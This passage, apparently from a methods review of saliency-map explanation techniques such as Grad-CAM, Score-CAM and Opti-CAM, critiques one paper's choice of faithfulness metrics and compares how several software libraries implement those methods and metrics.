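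They conclude that insertion and Average Drop are the more informative tests here, and that the maps beat the control on both. Their table gives no Average Drop for the control, so only the insertion result supports that claim. They also chose these metrics after the results were known. If they had named deletion as the main test beforehand, they would have had to report that the maps failed it.

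They prefer Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++ because of its lower Average Drop, but they also describe Grad-CAM's maps as broader, and a broader map loses less probability for that reason alone. Average Increase doesn't help to compare the two methods either. It was 0.5% for Grad-CAM, or one image in 200, because the probability can hardly rise when the network already assigns the full image a probability close to 1.

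The paper reports that none of the 200 maps was blank or uniform, and more papers should report this. With no failures in 200 images, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images).

### Software and its defaults

Libraries implement most of these methods and several of the metrics, but two libraries can compute different things under the same name. For Score-CAM, torchcam uses logits, as pytorch-grad-cam usually does, while interpretdl uses class probabilities, so the first thing to check is which of the two a library uses. Xplique's Average Gain requires a model that returns probabilities.

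The *muppet.explainers.opti cam* module in Euranova's MUPPET explanation library implements Opti-CAM. It takes feature maps from the last convolutional layer and sets hidden pixels to zero, which is black or the mean colour depending on how the image was prepared. It computes its loss with a "mask regularized" scorer, a name that suggests it can add a penalty on the mask. Opti-CAM's published objective has no such penalty, so a user should check that the penalty's weight is zero before calling the result Opti-CAM.

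Versions change, so a report should give the version number as well as the settings. The metric settings to record are the reference image, the step size, the rule for tied pixels, and whether masking comes before or after the colours are normalised.

A few tests with known results catch many mistakes before a long run. A map of ones, passed to the metric without rescaling, must give an Average Drop of exactly zero. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must produce the same map at the last layer of a ResNet. If deletion and insertion use the same reference image, the deletion area of a map must equal the insertion area of the reversed ranking, because the network receives the same images in both tests. If a library fails this last test, its two scores probably use different reference images or break ties differently. Repeating the test on a map without ties shows which.
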